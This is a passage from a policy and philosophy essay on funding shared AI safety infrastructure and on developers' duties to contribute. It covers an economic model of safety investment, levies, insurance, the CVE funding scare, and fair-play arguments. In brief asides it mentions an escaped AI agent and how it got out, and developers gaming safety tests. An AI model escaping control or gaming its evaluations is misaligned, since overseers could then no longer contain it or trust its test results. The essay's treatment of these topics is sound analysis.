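Defenders of the global public good frame can reply that the problem is how people govern such goods. Peacock (2022) makes this argument in *Vaccine nationalism will persist*, noting that the partnerships and foundations that stepped in to provide these goods are neither elected nor publicly accountable, and calling for citizens to have a say. That would help with who writes the rules, but it wouldn't pay for a Khmer test unless the citizens of richer countries voted to fund one.

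The UN's climate convention has a more practical answer in its principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities". Every country shares the task, but those that did more to cause the problem, and can better afford to fix it, do more. For AI, the countries where developers are based could pay for most of the testing and make their companies report incidents. Other countries could report failures they see and help write tests in their own languages.

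It would be better to apply the heavier duties wherever a company trains an advanced model than to copy the climate convention, which assigns them to a list of industrialised countries. That list leaves out China, where several leading AI developers are based. Under the activity-based rule, Malawi would owe very little for now, and a developer couldn't escape its duties by moving to a country with lighter ones, which Blomquist and colleagues call "regulatory flight". Every country would still need some basic monitoring, and poor countries would need outside money for it, as some did to eliminate smallpox.

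Another reply is that countries should build safety at home first. Blomquist and colleagues point out that the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant led to safer American plants before it contributed to international standards, and that aviation and food safety also began with local and national rules. Starting locally lets governments use the regulators they already have and makes clear who is responsible. It could also help with the language problem, since Brunei, Malaysia and Singapore could share one set of tests in Malay, with local slang added.

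The precedent is weaker for the dangers that matter most globally. A nuclear plant stays in one country, while people almost anywhere can use a new open-weight model on the day it is released. Blomquist and colleagues themselves warn that adding safeguards after deployment is likely to be far harder. Countries can take their time agreeing on how to handle a faulty lending model, but they need some common safeguards much sooner for models that could help people make biological weapons.

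Countries can share safety infrastructure without adopting a single set of rules. The IPS Journal essay recommends the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention as a model because it accepts different national laws if they achieve comparable results, which is called "functional equivalence". Member countries approve one another's assessments by "consensus minus one", so no single government can block a report. Under a similar agreement for AI, Indonesia could collect incident reports through an existing agency while Japan used its safety institute. Members would still have to agree on what counts as comparable, and a country with no one able to judge a technical report would have little influence over that decision.

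## Would developers supply enough of it unprompted, and who could pay?

Developers will build some safety tools without outside pressure, because an unsafe product costs them money. But they can't charge most of the people who benefit from a shared tool, so they may build too few.

### Reasons to expect too little

A company has less reason to prevent a harm that is spread over many people, arrives late or is hard to trace. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that AI often harms people outside the transaction. A woman who finds fake nude pictures of herself online may never have used the image generator, so its owner doesn't lose her as a customer. She may also struggle to sue, because responsibility is divided among the company that trained the model, the company that built the product and the person who used it. A developer that delays a release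 for more testing can also lose customers to a less careful rival.

Another problem for shared tools is that safety research costs a lot up front and rivals can learn from it without paying. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives this as a reason to expect too little safety research. A developer that makes only its own product safer can at least advertise the improvement.

These are reasons to expect undersupply, but they don't measure it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that competition doesn't always reduce safety and that its effect must be established case by case. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and calls for stronger incentives. That is good evidence that developers don't always use the methods they have, but weaker evidence that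 they lack shared ones.

### A model of who pays for safety

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a provider that sells access to a language model and several firms that build competing products on it. The example is travel agencies with chatbots. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses some of its reputation or pays a fine. The provider bears none of that cost, but it can charge more for a safer model. Everyone maximises profit, in this order:

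1. The provider decides how much safety training to give the model.
2. Each agency negotiates separately with the provider over the price of access.
3. Each agency decides how much further safety training to pay for.
4. The agencies compete for customers.

An agency's cost per unit of sales, before it pays for access, is

c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here n is the provider's safety training and k is the agency's own. The cost with a perfectly trained model is a, the penalty for imperfect training is b, and β determines how quickly that penalty shrinks. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 because the provider's general training data suits a travel agency less well than the agency's own data.

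Each agency wants a certain total amount of training and buys whatever the provider hasn't supplied. So if the provider supplies a little more, the agencies buy that much less, and the chatbots get no safer until the provider alone exceeds the total the agencies wanted. The provider's work can still save money, because it serves every agency at once.

Suppose extra training would cost the provider $6 million and save each of ten agencies $1 million, for a net gain of $4 million across the industry. The provider has to do the training before it negotiates the price, and if the two sides bargain equally well, it recovers only half of each saving, or $5 million in all. So it doesn't do the training. The agencies would be willing to cover the $1 million shortfall between them, but each negotiates alone.

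The shortfall can be large. If the agencies pay subscription fees and still do some training themselves, the provider invests φ^(1/(1−ρ)) times the amount that would maximize industry profit, where φ is the provider's share of the gains from a deal. If φ and ρ are both one half, it invests a quarter of that amount.

The agencies have the opposite problem. A safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs and lets it sell more, but some of its new customers come from other agencies, and the industry gains nothing when they move. An agency therefore values a cost saving at (2 + γ(m − 2))/(2 − γ) times its value to the industry, where m is the number of agencies and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how similar their products are. With ten agencies and γ at one half, the ratio is four. In that case, if β is 1, each agency wants twice as much training as would maximise the industry's profit.

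That isn't necessarily too much for society. With the same numbers, the agencies are only about 3% above the best level if we count customers' gains from the market as well as profits. This leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to customers. In an appendix, Tsoy finds that including this harm could raise or lower the best level, because firms with safer models also sell more, which creates more chances for accidents.

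The model assumes that the agencies are identical and that none drives another out of business. It also excludes catastrophes, which are the main reason people call AI safety a global public good. Tsoy argues that adding providers would mostly change the fees.

The provider's training is a club good, because only paying customers benefit from it. If the provider instead published a test suite as shared infrastructure, rival providers would benefit without paying, so the undersupply would probably be worse. The competition that makes the agencies spend more would also be weaker, since a firm can't win customers with a tool its rivals also have.

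### Developers bear some of the harm

A bad enough accident at one AI company could turn customers and governments against all of them. Trout compares this to Three Mile Island, the 1979 accident that damaged the reputation of the whole American nuclear industry. Developers would also die if AI killed everyone. Some people conclude that a well-informed developer would have no reason to race, and that the real danger is ignorance of what AI will do. If they are right, research would help more than a tax.

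But a developer that bears part of the harm still counts only that part. A chief executive has good reason to avoid dying in a catastrophe, but the company profits from moving quickly and doesn't bear the loss of the other eight billion lives. The incentive to protect the industry's reputation is weakened in the same way, on a smaller scale, because each developer benefits from its rivals' caution whether or not it is cautious itself. The point about ignorance also seems to strengthen the case for shared tests, since knowledge of a risk is non-rival.

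Industries sometimes organise themselves. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes how more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers after one exploded at a German brewery in 1865, killing one person. The association grew into the TÜV inspection system, which now covers cars and medical devices. The precedent is encouraging, but the entrepreneurs acted only after a fatal accident. They also had a stronger incentive, because a business kept much of the benefit of having its own boiler inspected, whereas an AI developer that publishes a safety test does not.

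### When one developer is big enough

The economist Mancur Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member would gain enough from a good to pay for all of it. The ten developers in the first section's example would be privileged if one of them valued the $10 million test suite at $12 million instead of $3 million. That developer would build the suite and come out $2 million ahead.

This account may fit AI rather well, because a few very large companies do much of the most advanced work. But a large developer will still build too little. If a second set of tests would cost it another $10 million and bring it $8 million in benefits, it won't build them, even if everyone else would gain $60 million.

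A developer may also build the suite and keep it to itself. Suppose the suite is worth $12 million to the developer if its rivals don't have it, but only $11 million if they do. The developer builds it either way, but makes $1 million more by not sharing.

### What developers have given away

Developers have supplied a fair amount of shared safety infrastructure. OpenAI has released free classifiers and published its audits of coding tests, and Anthropic has published its method for cheap screening. OpenAI, Google and two other companies founded ROOST, a non-profit for shared safety tools, with $27 million. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has an AI Safety Fund that combines company and philanthropic money.

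Much of this is what one would expect from a privileged group. Developers tend to share what they needed anyway, and they often keep something back, as OpenAI did with its better classifier. The UK government, not a developer, created Inspect. Supply looks worst for incident data, since the companies with the most to report had not joined the alliance behind SAFE.

ROOST's $27 million in founding money is small next to what developers spend on AI. Koivula and Tlaie put the 2025 capital spending of top AI companies at between $19 billion and $100 billion each, so the founding money was about 0.14% of the lowest figure. This comparison excludes the staff time behind the free tools, which may well have cost more.

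### How much would be enough?

Samuelson's condition requires adding up the benefit to everyone, which nobody has done for AI safety infrastructure. Airbags are an example of how to do this sum. Americans spend about $6 billion a year on them and avoid about 5,000 deaths, according to Platypus Economics, an economics newsletter. That is $1.2 million per life saved. US regulators value a life saved at around $10 million, so airbags are worth much more than they cost.

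At the same value, spending $100 million a year on shared AI safety infrastructure would be worthwhile if it prevented an average of ten deaths a year. It could do that by lowering the yearly chance of an accident that killed all eight billion people by one in 800 million. The newsletter's author concludes that society should spend far more on AI safety, using a framework by the economist Chad Jones, who is now on leave from Stanford to work at Anthropic. But it is hard to know whether another $100 million of tests would reduce the risk at all.

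### Who would control the money?

| Way to pay | Who controls the money | What could compromise independence |
|---|---|---|
| **General taxes** | The government that pays | Politicians can cut the budget or steer the work |
| **Levy on developers** | A government or public agency | The agency's budget grows only if the industry does |
| **Fee for each test** | The tester | Testers may go easy on developers that choose them |
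| **Pooled industry fund** | The fund's board | Developers can influence the board or stop paying |
| **Philanthropy** | The donor | Testers may neglect risks that don't interest the donor |
| **Compulsory insurance** | The insurer | The insurer may compete for developers' business or belong to them |

### One government pays

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list gives each known software flaw a number, so that security teams everywhere can tell whether they are discussing the same flaw. It is about as close to a global public good as security infrastructure gets, and it nearly ran out of money in April 2025.

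CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, pays MITRE, a non-profit, to run the list. On 15 April, MITRE warned the programme's board that the government did not intend to renew the contract, which was about to expire. MITRE told The Record (*CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE for 11 months*) that a lapse would stop new entries and eventually close the website, though the old records would remain on GitHub, a site for sharing code. A public good like this needs continued funding to stay current, even if copies of its existing records can survive without it.

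CISA extended the contract that evening for 11 months. Hartman later said for the agency, in *Statement from Matt Hartman on the CVE Program*, that there had been "no funding issue", only a problem of contract administration. That is a little hard to reconcile with MITRE's statement that CISA had "identified incremental funding". The difference hardly matters to security teams outside the United States, because they depended on a contract they had no say in either way.

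Some of the programme's board members had long worried about this and had spent a year planning a non-profit to take over the list. On 16 April they announced the CVE Foundation (2025) to end the programme's reliance on "a single government sponsor". Luxembourg's incident response centre also launched a decentralised alternative, according to The Stack. A second list is a useful backup if the first closes, but if the two number the same flaws differently, security teams lose part of the benefit of a common list.

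The CVE programme's funding now looks safer. Its board heard in January 2026 that there would be "no funding cliff in March", according to a copy of a news article on longform.social. Brumfield's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* cites sources who say the programme now has a protected line in CISA's budget. But ChannelNews' *Le financement du programme CVE finalement pérennisé par la Cisa* reports that even the board doesn't know what the new contract contains.

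Congress could make the arrangement more secure. In June 2026, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on a plan to write CISA's role into law through the annual defence bill. By August, officials were warning that rigid rules could stop the programme from adapting, according to DiMolfetta's *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*. They have a point, because the work is changing quickly. AI is helping people find more flaws, and IT Pro's *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* gives a forecast of 96,000 new entries for 2026. AI developers are therefore adding to the workload of a service that American taxpayers fund.

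An AI test suite or incident database that relied on one government would face the same risk. Several governments could share the cost, as CERN's members do. If one of them withdrew, the budget would shrink, but the programme would probably continue.

### A levy on developers

Whether or not developers have a moral duty to pay, a levy would stop them from free-riding, at least in the countries that impose it. If developers' revenue came to $100 billion a year, a levy of 0.1% would raise $100 million, of which a developer with $20 billion in revenue would pay $20 million. One year of the levy would more than cover CISA's contract with MITRE, which was worth $57.8 million, possibly for more than one year.

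A government could use the money to pay a provider for safety work that benefits its customers and rivals. Tsoy suggests a similar subsidy to the provider, which the regulator would fund partly by raising taxes on the industry. In the travel example, the tax would collect the missing $1 million from the agencies and still leave them better off.

A flat levy doesn't reward caution, since a careful developer and a careless one with the same revenue pay the same amount. Governments could charge more for models that do badly on safety tests, but developers would then have an even stronger reason to game the tests. It seems better to use the levy to raise money and to use other rules to make developers careful. The law should also reserve the money for safety work, or a finance ministry may spend it on something else.

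### A pooled fund

Koivula and Tlaie want the largest AI companies to pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. That would be about $10 million to $50 million per company, which they say is similar to what large American companies pay their auditors. An independent non-profit would run the fund, and would choose and pay the people who assess each company's models.

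Their cautionary example is Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees. When signs of fraud appeared, Andersen ignored them. Under the proposal, an assessor that wrote a harsh report wouldn't lose the developer's business, because the developer wouldn't be its customer. Assessors would also rotate between companies and could report interference through a protected channel.

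The weakness is that companies would join voluntarily. As in the test-suite example, each would be better off letting the others pay, and a company that disliked its assessment could threaten to leave. Koivula and Tlaie also want the Frontier Model Forum to convene the founders and provide the first money, which would give developers considerable influence while the fund was writing its rules. A law that made contributions compulsory would fix the first problem and turn the fund into a levy, but governments would still have to keep developers from controlling the board.

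### Philanthropy

Donors can pay for work that neither companies nor governments want, and they can move faster than a legislature. Koivula and Tlaie credit them with helping to fill the gap so far, but consider their money too unpredictable and scarce to support a large testing industry. Philanthropy probably suits new ideas better than upkeep. A donor might pay for the first version of an incident database, but somebody still has to check the reports in its tenth year, when donors may have moved on.

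### Insurance

A company can't pay more in damages than it owns, so it has little financial reason to worry about harm beyond that amount. An insurer that has agreed to cover some of that harm does. It can fund safety research, charge careless developers more or refuse to cover them. But a developer may take less care if it knows somebody else will pay, so insurance makes people safer only if the insurer's efforts outweigh this effect.

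Insurers have a mixed record. Trout notes that critics have documented insurers underpricing cover to win customers, or encouraging clients to tick boxes and hide information. Trout therefore wants a law that requires developers to insure against catastrophes but not against other harms. One specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders, would cover the few largest developers. A developer couldn't satisfy the law by setting up its own insurer. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which did not fund the research but might gain from such a law.

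A mutual insurer would give each developer a financial reason to care about its rivals' safety, since members would share the cost of an accident at any of them. The insurer would also have a reason to fund research that no member would pay for alone. Setting premiums would be hard, because nobody has a record of AI catastrophes to base them on.

The mutual would be a club, and its members might prefer to keep what they learned to themselves. A law that required them to buy insurance could also require the insurer to publish its safety research and anonymised loss data, so the public would benefit even in years without claims.

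## Does a duty to contribute follow from something being a public good?

No duty to contribute follows from the economic definition alone. Calling a good non-rival and non-excludable describes how people can use it. The conclusion that developers owe a contribution also requires a moral premise, and the choice of premise affects which developers owe something, how much, and to whom.

### The missing premise

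The argument often runs something like this:

1. A shared record of AI failures is a public good.
2. Markets supply too little of public goods.
3. So developers ought to contribute to the record.

The third step does not follow from the first two. A dentist in Lisbon also benefits from the record, but nobody thinks she has to help compile it. Any claim that developers owe more than she does needs a further reason.

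Samuelson's condition gives the amount of a public good beyond which another unit would cost more than it is worth. That amount is the same whether developers, taxpayers or a wealthy donor pays, so the condition doesn't show who, if anyone, has a duty to contribute.

Even free-riding isn't always wrong. Cullity (1995), in *Moral Free Riding*, notes that people can free-ride on an objectionable scheme, such as a cartel. When the members limit their output to keep prices up, an outsider can sell at the high price without limiting its own. Few people would say the outsider owes the cartel a contribution.

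### Fair play

The best-known candidate for the missing premise is fair play, the idea that people who benefit from a joint effort should do their share of the work. In *The Principle of Fair Play*, Simmons (1979) credits the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart with the first concise version. Hart argued in 1955 that people who restrict their own liberty under the rules of a joint enterprise have a right to "a similar submission" from those who have benefited.

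In 1964, John Rawls added the conditions that the scheme be just and mutually beneficial, that cooperating require some sacrifice from each person, and that it be possible to enjoy the benefits without cooperating. He also required that a person have accepted the benefits, whereas Hart had required only that the person benefited.

Robert Nozick attacked the principle with an example that Simmons quotes at length. Your neighbours find a public address system and decide to entertain the neighbourhood. They assign each adult, including you, a day to play records, read the news and tell funny stories. You sometimes open your window and enjoy listening. After 138 days your turn comes. Nozick thinks you owe nothing, because you might rather have no entertainment and keep your day than have a year of it and give up a day. He says people can't simply give others benefits and then demand something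 in return.

Nozick considers requiring that the benefits be worth more to you than what you give up to do your share. He doesn't think this is enough to save the principle, because the person who gets least out of the broadcasts could still owe as much as the person who gets most. Simmons answers that a fair share can be proportional to the benefit, so the person who gets least might owe an hour of broadcasting and the enthusiasts a day and a half each.

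Simmons's main reply is that Nozick overlooks the difference between accepting a benefit and merely receiving it. Suppose the tap water turns yellow and the neighbours vote to dig a well. Jones votes against it and refuses to pay, then takes water home from the well every night. He never consented to the scheme, but he is clearly free-riding and owes a share. Somebody who lives within earshot of a loudspeaker merely receives a benefit. On Simmons's account, a person accepts a benefit only if they try to get it and succeed, or take it willingly and knowingly. Taking it knowingly includes understanding that a cooperative scheme produced it, and taking it willingly includes thinking it worth the burden of contributing.

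It matters whether people can easily avoid a good, which the definition of a public good doesn't specify. Nobody can stop a developer from reading a published incident report, but the developer can choose not to read it. It can't decline a lower risk of a man-made pandemic. Simmons calls benefits that people can easily avoid "readily available" and those they can't "open". People who get a readily available benefit have usually accepted it, but he thinks most people who get an open one have not.

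### Benefits that nobody can decline

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* gives an example that supports a broader duty. Tigers threaten a village, and somebody proposes that everyone collect wood for a fence. A villager who refuses but still gets the fence's protection seems to be acting unfairly. Several philosophers have tried to explain why this case differs from the loudspeaker case.

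Richard Arneson argues that people cannot choose whether to accept some goods. Under his 1982 principle, which Cullity quotes, people who contribute their fair share to a good have a right that its other beneficiaries do the same, provided several conditions hold. The good must be non-excludable and benefit each of them enough to justify their contribution, and the contributions must be divided fairly. The beneficiaries must have accepted the good, unless accepting it was impossible. It must also be unfeasible to attract contributors with private rewards. This last condition could exempt some AI schemes, because an incident exchange that sends its members useful early warnings may attract contributors without appealing to duty.

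Klosko (1987), in *Presumptive Benefit, Fairness, and Political Obligation*, thinks that whether people have a duty to contribute to a public good depends on how important the good is. He imagines a small territory whose neighbours have announced that they will massacre its inhabitants. The inhabitants introduce compulsory military service, and one of them would rather go about his business. Klosko says this person has a duty to serve even though he never asked for protection, because nobody can do without it, though ill health or a conscientious objection could outweigh the duty. Nozick's example of public entertainment shows little about goods that everyone needs, because people can do without entertainment.

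Klosko's duty applies only if the benefits to the community clearly exceed the burdens and both are fairly distributed. He writes that "hopeless causes require volunteers." The defenders of the Alamo, for example, couldn't have obliged a dissenter to stay and fight in 1836, because they faced a much larger Mexican army and had almost no chance of winning.

Cullity judges a demand to contribute by asking what would happen if everyone had to honour similar demands. In one of his examples, elves repair your shoes overnight without asking and send you a bill. You can ignore it, because if people had to pay for every unrequested service that was worth its price, trade would become so inefficient that practically everyone would be poorer. In another, all but one of the fishermen on a lake agree to stop polluting it and help clean it up. The one who refuses says he never asked for cleaner water.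 He still acts unfairly, because everyone would be better off if they all had to make a fair sacrifice to protect a shared livelihood. He relies on other people's willingness to bear a burden while exempting himself from it.

Cullity adds two more conditions. Taking part has to leave the person better off overall, and the refusal must not be a way of raising a legitimate moral objection to the scheme. If a small developer refused to adopt a common safety standard because large companies had designed it to shut out competitors, the developer would be raising such an objection, so its refusal wouldn't be unfair.

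Cullity expects his fisherman example to be controversial, and a firm believer in Nozick's view could reject the fence example as well. But protection against catastrophe is much more like the fence than like the loudspeakers, so Nozick's examples are weak evidence against a duty to help provide it.

### Two developers

Suppose one developer tests its models with other companies' test suites, improves its monitoring after reading their incident reports, and shares nothing of its own. That developer is in much the same position as Jones. Even on Simmons's narrow view, it owes a contribution, provided it knows that a joint effort produced what it uses.

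That proviso leaves out some of the best shared tools. UK AISI gave Inspect away under a licence that doesn't require users to contribute anything. A developer that uses it has accepted a gift, and perhaps ought to be grateful, but it hasn't taken advantage of people who were keeping to a bargain. SAFE, the proposed exchange for reports of AI security failures, would be a clearer case, because its members would have to report their incidents. If SAFE published its lessons, a company that relied on them while hiding its failures would be exploiting the members' candour.

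A second developer uses none of this and never asked for it, but still benefits because other companies' caution lowers the risk of a catastrophe. Simmons would say it owes nothing unless it accepts this benefit willingly and knowingly. The developer might meet that condition if its executives had publicly said the shared work was worth the cost, though few companies would say so this directly.

Klosko would say that a developer should contribute to whatever protects people from catastrophe, but need not contribute to a scheme that only ranks chatbots by their writing. He allows a scheme that provides something essential to add less important services, and developers can be expected to contribute to those too as long as the whole package remains fair and worthwhile. A body that tested whether models help with biological weapons could therefore add the writing rankings later.

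On Cullity's view, the second developer would probably also owe a share, though only some of its benefits would count toward what it owed. If one of the fishermen found treasure inside a fish, he wouldn't owe more, because the others were not cleaning the lake to find treasure. Likewise, if developers set up a scheme to prevent catastrophes, a rise in the industry's share prices wouldn't increase what a developer owed. In *Cooperation and Public Goods*, Cullity goes further and says it can be wrong to be unwilling to pay even for public goods one doesn't receive.

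How much a developer owes also depends on how well the scheme works. Nobody has measured how far one more test suite reduces the risk of catastrophe, so a developer could reasonably object to paying a lot for one. It would have a weaker case for refusing to describe an incident it had already investigated, because writing the description takes little work.

### Who owes whom

The principle of fair play divides the cost strangely if shares are proportional to benefits. The test suite in the first section cost $10 million and was worth $3 million to each of ten developers and $70 million to everyone else combined. Each developer would owe $300,000, or $3 million between the ten, and the rest of the world would owe $7 million towards finding dangers in the developers' own products.

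Fair play also doesn't explain what a developer owes to the people its model might harm. Hart thought that people in a joint enterprise owed the duty of fair play to one another. Arneson (2011) makes the same point about attempts to base obedience to the law on fair play, where a citizen owes the duty to fellow citizens who cooperate. A developer that free-rides would therefore wrong the companies and institutes that did the work.

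Villagers who build a fence to keep out tigers are not to blame for the tigers. Some AI developers, however, created the risks that shared safety infrastructure is meant to reduce.

### Responsibility for risk

A person who breeds tigers ought to cage them, whatever the neighbours decide about building a fence. This follows from the general premise that whoever creates a danger must prevent the harm or pay for it. The premise applies even when no public good is involved. If a factory's waste poisons one farmer's well, the factory ought to put it right even though only the farmer is harmed.

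Baltzly (2024), in *Two (Lay) Dogmas on Externalities*, argues that people too often treat externalities and public goods as the same thing. An externality is a side effect of something that people already make and sell. It is a cost or benefit to people who had no part in the decision, whether a whole country or a single person. The problem with public goods is that useful things don't get made because people could use them without paying.

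David Friedman, whom Baltzly quotes, treats externalities and public goods as two ways of describing the same problem. If pollution is a negative externality, then refraining from pollution is a public good. By the same reasoning, a developer that holds back a dangerous model has supplied the world with a public good. The harm avoided is the same under either description, but this reasoning ignores who would have caused it. A man who decides not to poison a town's reservoir hasn't contributed to its water supply in the way the people who built the reservoir have, and he isn't entitled to payment from the town.

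Baltzly is concerned with policy. He thinks that people who confuse the two ideas overlook solutions that the parties could negotiate themselves. "Externality" is also only a description. The pollution would end whether the farmer paid the factory to stop or the factory paid. Saying that the factory should bear the cost requires a moral premise.

Applied to AI, the premise requires developers to test their models for foreseeable dangers, monitor how the models behave in use, repair faults and compensate people they harm. What each developer owes depends on the danger it creates. A company with a small translation model would owe little, even if it gained a lot from other people's tests. If the ten developers in the example created equal risks and needed the suite to control them, each would owe $1 million and the public would owe nothing. That is over three times each developer's share under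 fair play.

It is often hard to say who created a danger. A criminal who gets help from a chatbot bears most of the blame, but the developer may have been able to foresee the misuse, and another company may have built the product and removed a safeguard. The premise also needs a standard of reasonable care, because every useful product carries some risk. Paying for harm afterward can't replace preventing it when the harm could cost more than the company owns or leave nobody alive to compensate.

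The premise doesn't always require sharing. A developer that tested its models thoroughly and made them safe could keep its methods secret without endangering anyone. Its rivals' customers might be less safe than if it had shared those methods, but the developer wouldn't have created that danger.

### Does the public-good label let developers off?

If developers already owe safety to the people they endanger, calling safety a public good may turn a company's own obligation into a shared one. Governments pay for tests, volunteers compile incident records and foundations fund research, while the company whose product made this work necessary is only one contributor among many. When something goes wrong, the company can point out that a government institute had tested the model.

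Blomquist and colleagues share this concern. They accept that there are clear moral arguments for the leading AI organisations and states to act directly, and warn that the public-good frame "potentially risks diluting this focused accountability". They also think the frame could discourage companies from investing in safety research, because a company might have to share advances it had paid to develop.

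It is hard to tell how much this happens, because nobody can observe what a developer would have spent under a different label. But the worry has some basis, since dividing the cost in proportion to benefit alone leaves the rest of the world with a $7 million bill and moves most of the cost away from the companies that create the danger.

The best reply is that one company can't produce a shared record or a common test by itself. It can't tell from its own incident records that the same fault has appeared in four rivals' products. If ten developers each tested their own models conscientiously but separately, customers couldn't compare the ten sets of scores. Blomquist and colleagues suggest matching the remedy to the task. It wastes time to press individual firms for safety work that needs international coordination, or to negotiate an international agreement for work that one firm could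 do itself.

Responsibility for a risk can require cooperation. Two builders digging on either side of a shared wall must each keep it standing, and neither can do that without knowing the other's plans, so they must share them. Similarly, a developer that can't make its model reasonably safe without pooled incident data has a duty to help pool it. The developer needs the pooled data to meet its own obligation, and it should bear a share of the cost that reflects the danger it creates.

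It seems best to start with what each developer owes for its own products and use the public-good argument for what remains. A company that runs a test network should be the one to seal it off from the internet. Keeping a general record of faults, including those in software a hospital built for itself, is a job for a wider group, and it is fair to ask taxpayers to pay for some of it.

### Help that costs little

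A hiker who finds a collapsed bridge ought to block the road, even though she didn't damage the bridge and has never driven over it. The premise is that people should prevent serious harm when they can do so with little sacrifice.

Non-rivalry matters to this premise because it makes some kinds of help cheap. A developer that has built a test for dangerous abilities can give away copies and keep its own. In the previous section's example, sharing the suite with rivals would cost its maker $1 million. If nine other developers valued it at $3 million each and everyone else together valued it at $70 million, sharing it would produce $97 million of benefit. The maker would struggle to justify keeping the suite to itself, unless the questions could help attackers or would lose their value once rivals trained on them. In that case, it could give the suite to a trusted tester.

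This premise applies to anyone who can help. A bank or an oil company could pay for a $10 million suite as easily as many developers could, so the premise doesn't explain why developers in particular should pay. Small costs also add up, so a company that took every cheap opportunity to do good would soon spend a lot. The premise therefore makes a stronger case for releasing something that already exists than for maintaining an institution for twenty years.

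### A duty to warn

The hiker has a stronger duty if she is the only person who knows the bridge is dangerous, because no one else can warn the drivers, whereas anyone with money can pay for repairs. The fourth premise is therefore that a party with special knowledge of a danger should tell the people at risk or those who can protect them.

A duty to warn of known dangers fits incident data well, because often only the developer has the logs, as OpenAI did before the break-in at Hugging Face. The duty also applies to cloud providers, outside testers and individual employees who learn of a danger, even if they did nothing to cause it.

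The duty is to give a warning that other people can use. For an escaped agent, that would mean saying what kind of system it was, how it got out and how others can check for the same problem. The duty doesn't require publishing the raw logs or paying for a database, but it gives companies a reason to help set up a channel for warnings. Airlines lacked such a channel before the 1974 crash near Dulles.

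The lawsuits a warning can bring are only partly a good excuse for companies to stay silent. If a company has to pay for harm it caused, it already owed that money, so the payment shouldn't count as a cost of the warning. Groundless claims are a real cost, as is losing customers to rivals that kept quiet. A warning can also help attackers, which is a reason to tell the affected companies first and the public after they have repaired the fault.

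The main weakness of this premise is that a company can avoid the duty by not looking for dangers. Responsibility for risk addresses this, since a company that creates a danger has a duty to look for it.

### When other developers do not comply

A duty of fair play can apply even when a scheme would work without everyone's cooperation. Simmons imagines a community that bans watering lawns in the evening to preserve water pressure, although the pressure would hold even if half the residents watered then. A resident who waters in the evening does no harm but still takes advantage of the others. Likewise, a developer can't excuse its failure to report incidents on the grounds that the incident record works well enough without its reports.

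The duty weakens as more developers drop out. If too few remain for the scheme to achieve anything, those who stay make a sacrifice for nothing. Cubitt and Drouvelis report survey experiments in which people's moral judgments of a free rider also depended strongly on how others behaved. This is evidence of what people believe rather than of what is right, but it suggests that a developer that stays silent will face little blame if the rest of the industry is silent too.

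If nobody contributes, there is nothing to free-ride on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the possibility that a group could therefore bring catastrophe on itself without any member wronging another. It suggests that this is uncommon in practice, because outsiders usually have a complaint. A generation that inherits exhausted land, for example, can say that earlier generations took more than their share. With AI, the outsiders are the people who never took part in the developers' race. Fair play among developers stops supporting a duty to contribute when compliance is worst, so it is a poor sole basis for a duty meant to protect the public.

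A developer is responsible for the risks it creates, whatever other developers do. It may argue that if it stops to run more tests, a less careful rival will take its customers and the world will be no safer. That may be true, and it is a good argument for a rule that applies to both. But it doesn't excuse releasing a dangerous product, just as the threat of losing orders to a competitor doesn't excuse a factory for dumping waste.

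The premises also differ on whether a developer must make up for what others fail to do. Suppose nine of the ten developers refuse to pay for the test suite. Under fair play, the tenth still owes at most $300,000, and the low-cost premise wouldn't require it to pay $10 million either. But if the tenth developer can't make its own model reasonably safe without the suite, responsibility for risk requires it to pay for the whole suite, find another way to control the danger, or keep the model off the market.

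Even when a developer has a duty to contribute, other developers may not be entitled to enforce it. Cullity thinks the fishermen should leave force to the police, because practically everyone would be worse off if people enforced their own complaints of unfairness. By the same reasoning, developers that share their incident data can criticise one that doesn't, but only a public authority should compel it to share.

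| Premise | Who has the duty | What they owe | If other developers don't comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fair play** | Those who accept a scheme's benefits and, on broader views, some who can't avoid them | A share in proportion to the benefit | Holds while enough others contribute for the scheme to work |
| **Responsibility for risk** | Whoever creates the danger | Prevention or payment, in proportion to the danger | Holds in full, and may cost more |
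| **Help at low cost** | Anyone able to help | Cheap help, such as a copy of an existing test | Holds until the cost becomes large |
| **Special knowledge** | Whoever knows of a danger that others don't | A timely warning to people who can act on it | Holds, and the warning is worth more if others are silent |

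## Which duties would developers have, and which does the law already impose?

The premises in the last section point to six possible duties for developers: giving evaluators access, keeping tests out of training data, reporting incidents and near misses, publishing the lessons from them, sharing screening tools, and helping pay for the shared infrastructure's upkeep. Laws in the European Union (EU), California and New York already require developers to report serious incidents. But the reports go to regulators, and the laws do much less to get useful information to other developers or the public.

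### Which companies the laws cover

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Developers must evaluate these models, protect them from theft, reduce their risks and report serious incidents without undue delay. A code of practice from July 2025 gives the details. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part, with a statement from the experts who led the drafting. They assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to comply.

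Developers must obey the Act whether or not they sign the voluntary code. A developer that refuses to sign, as Meta did in 2025, has to show in some other way that it meets Article 55. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission, the EU's executive, can demand information, get access to models or order a recall.

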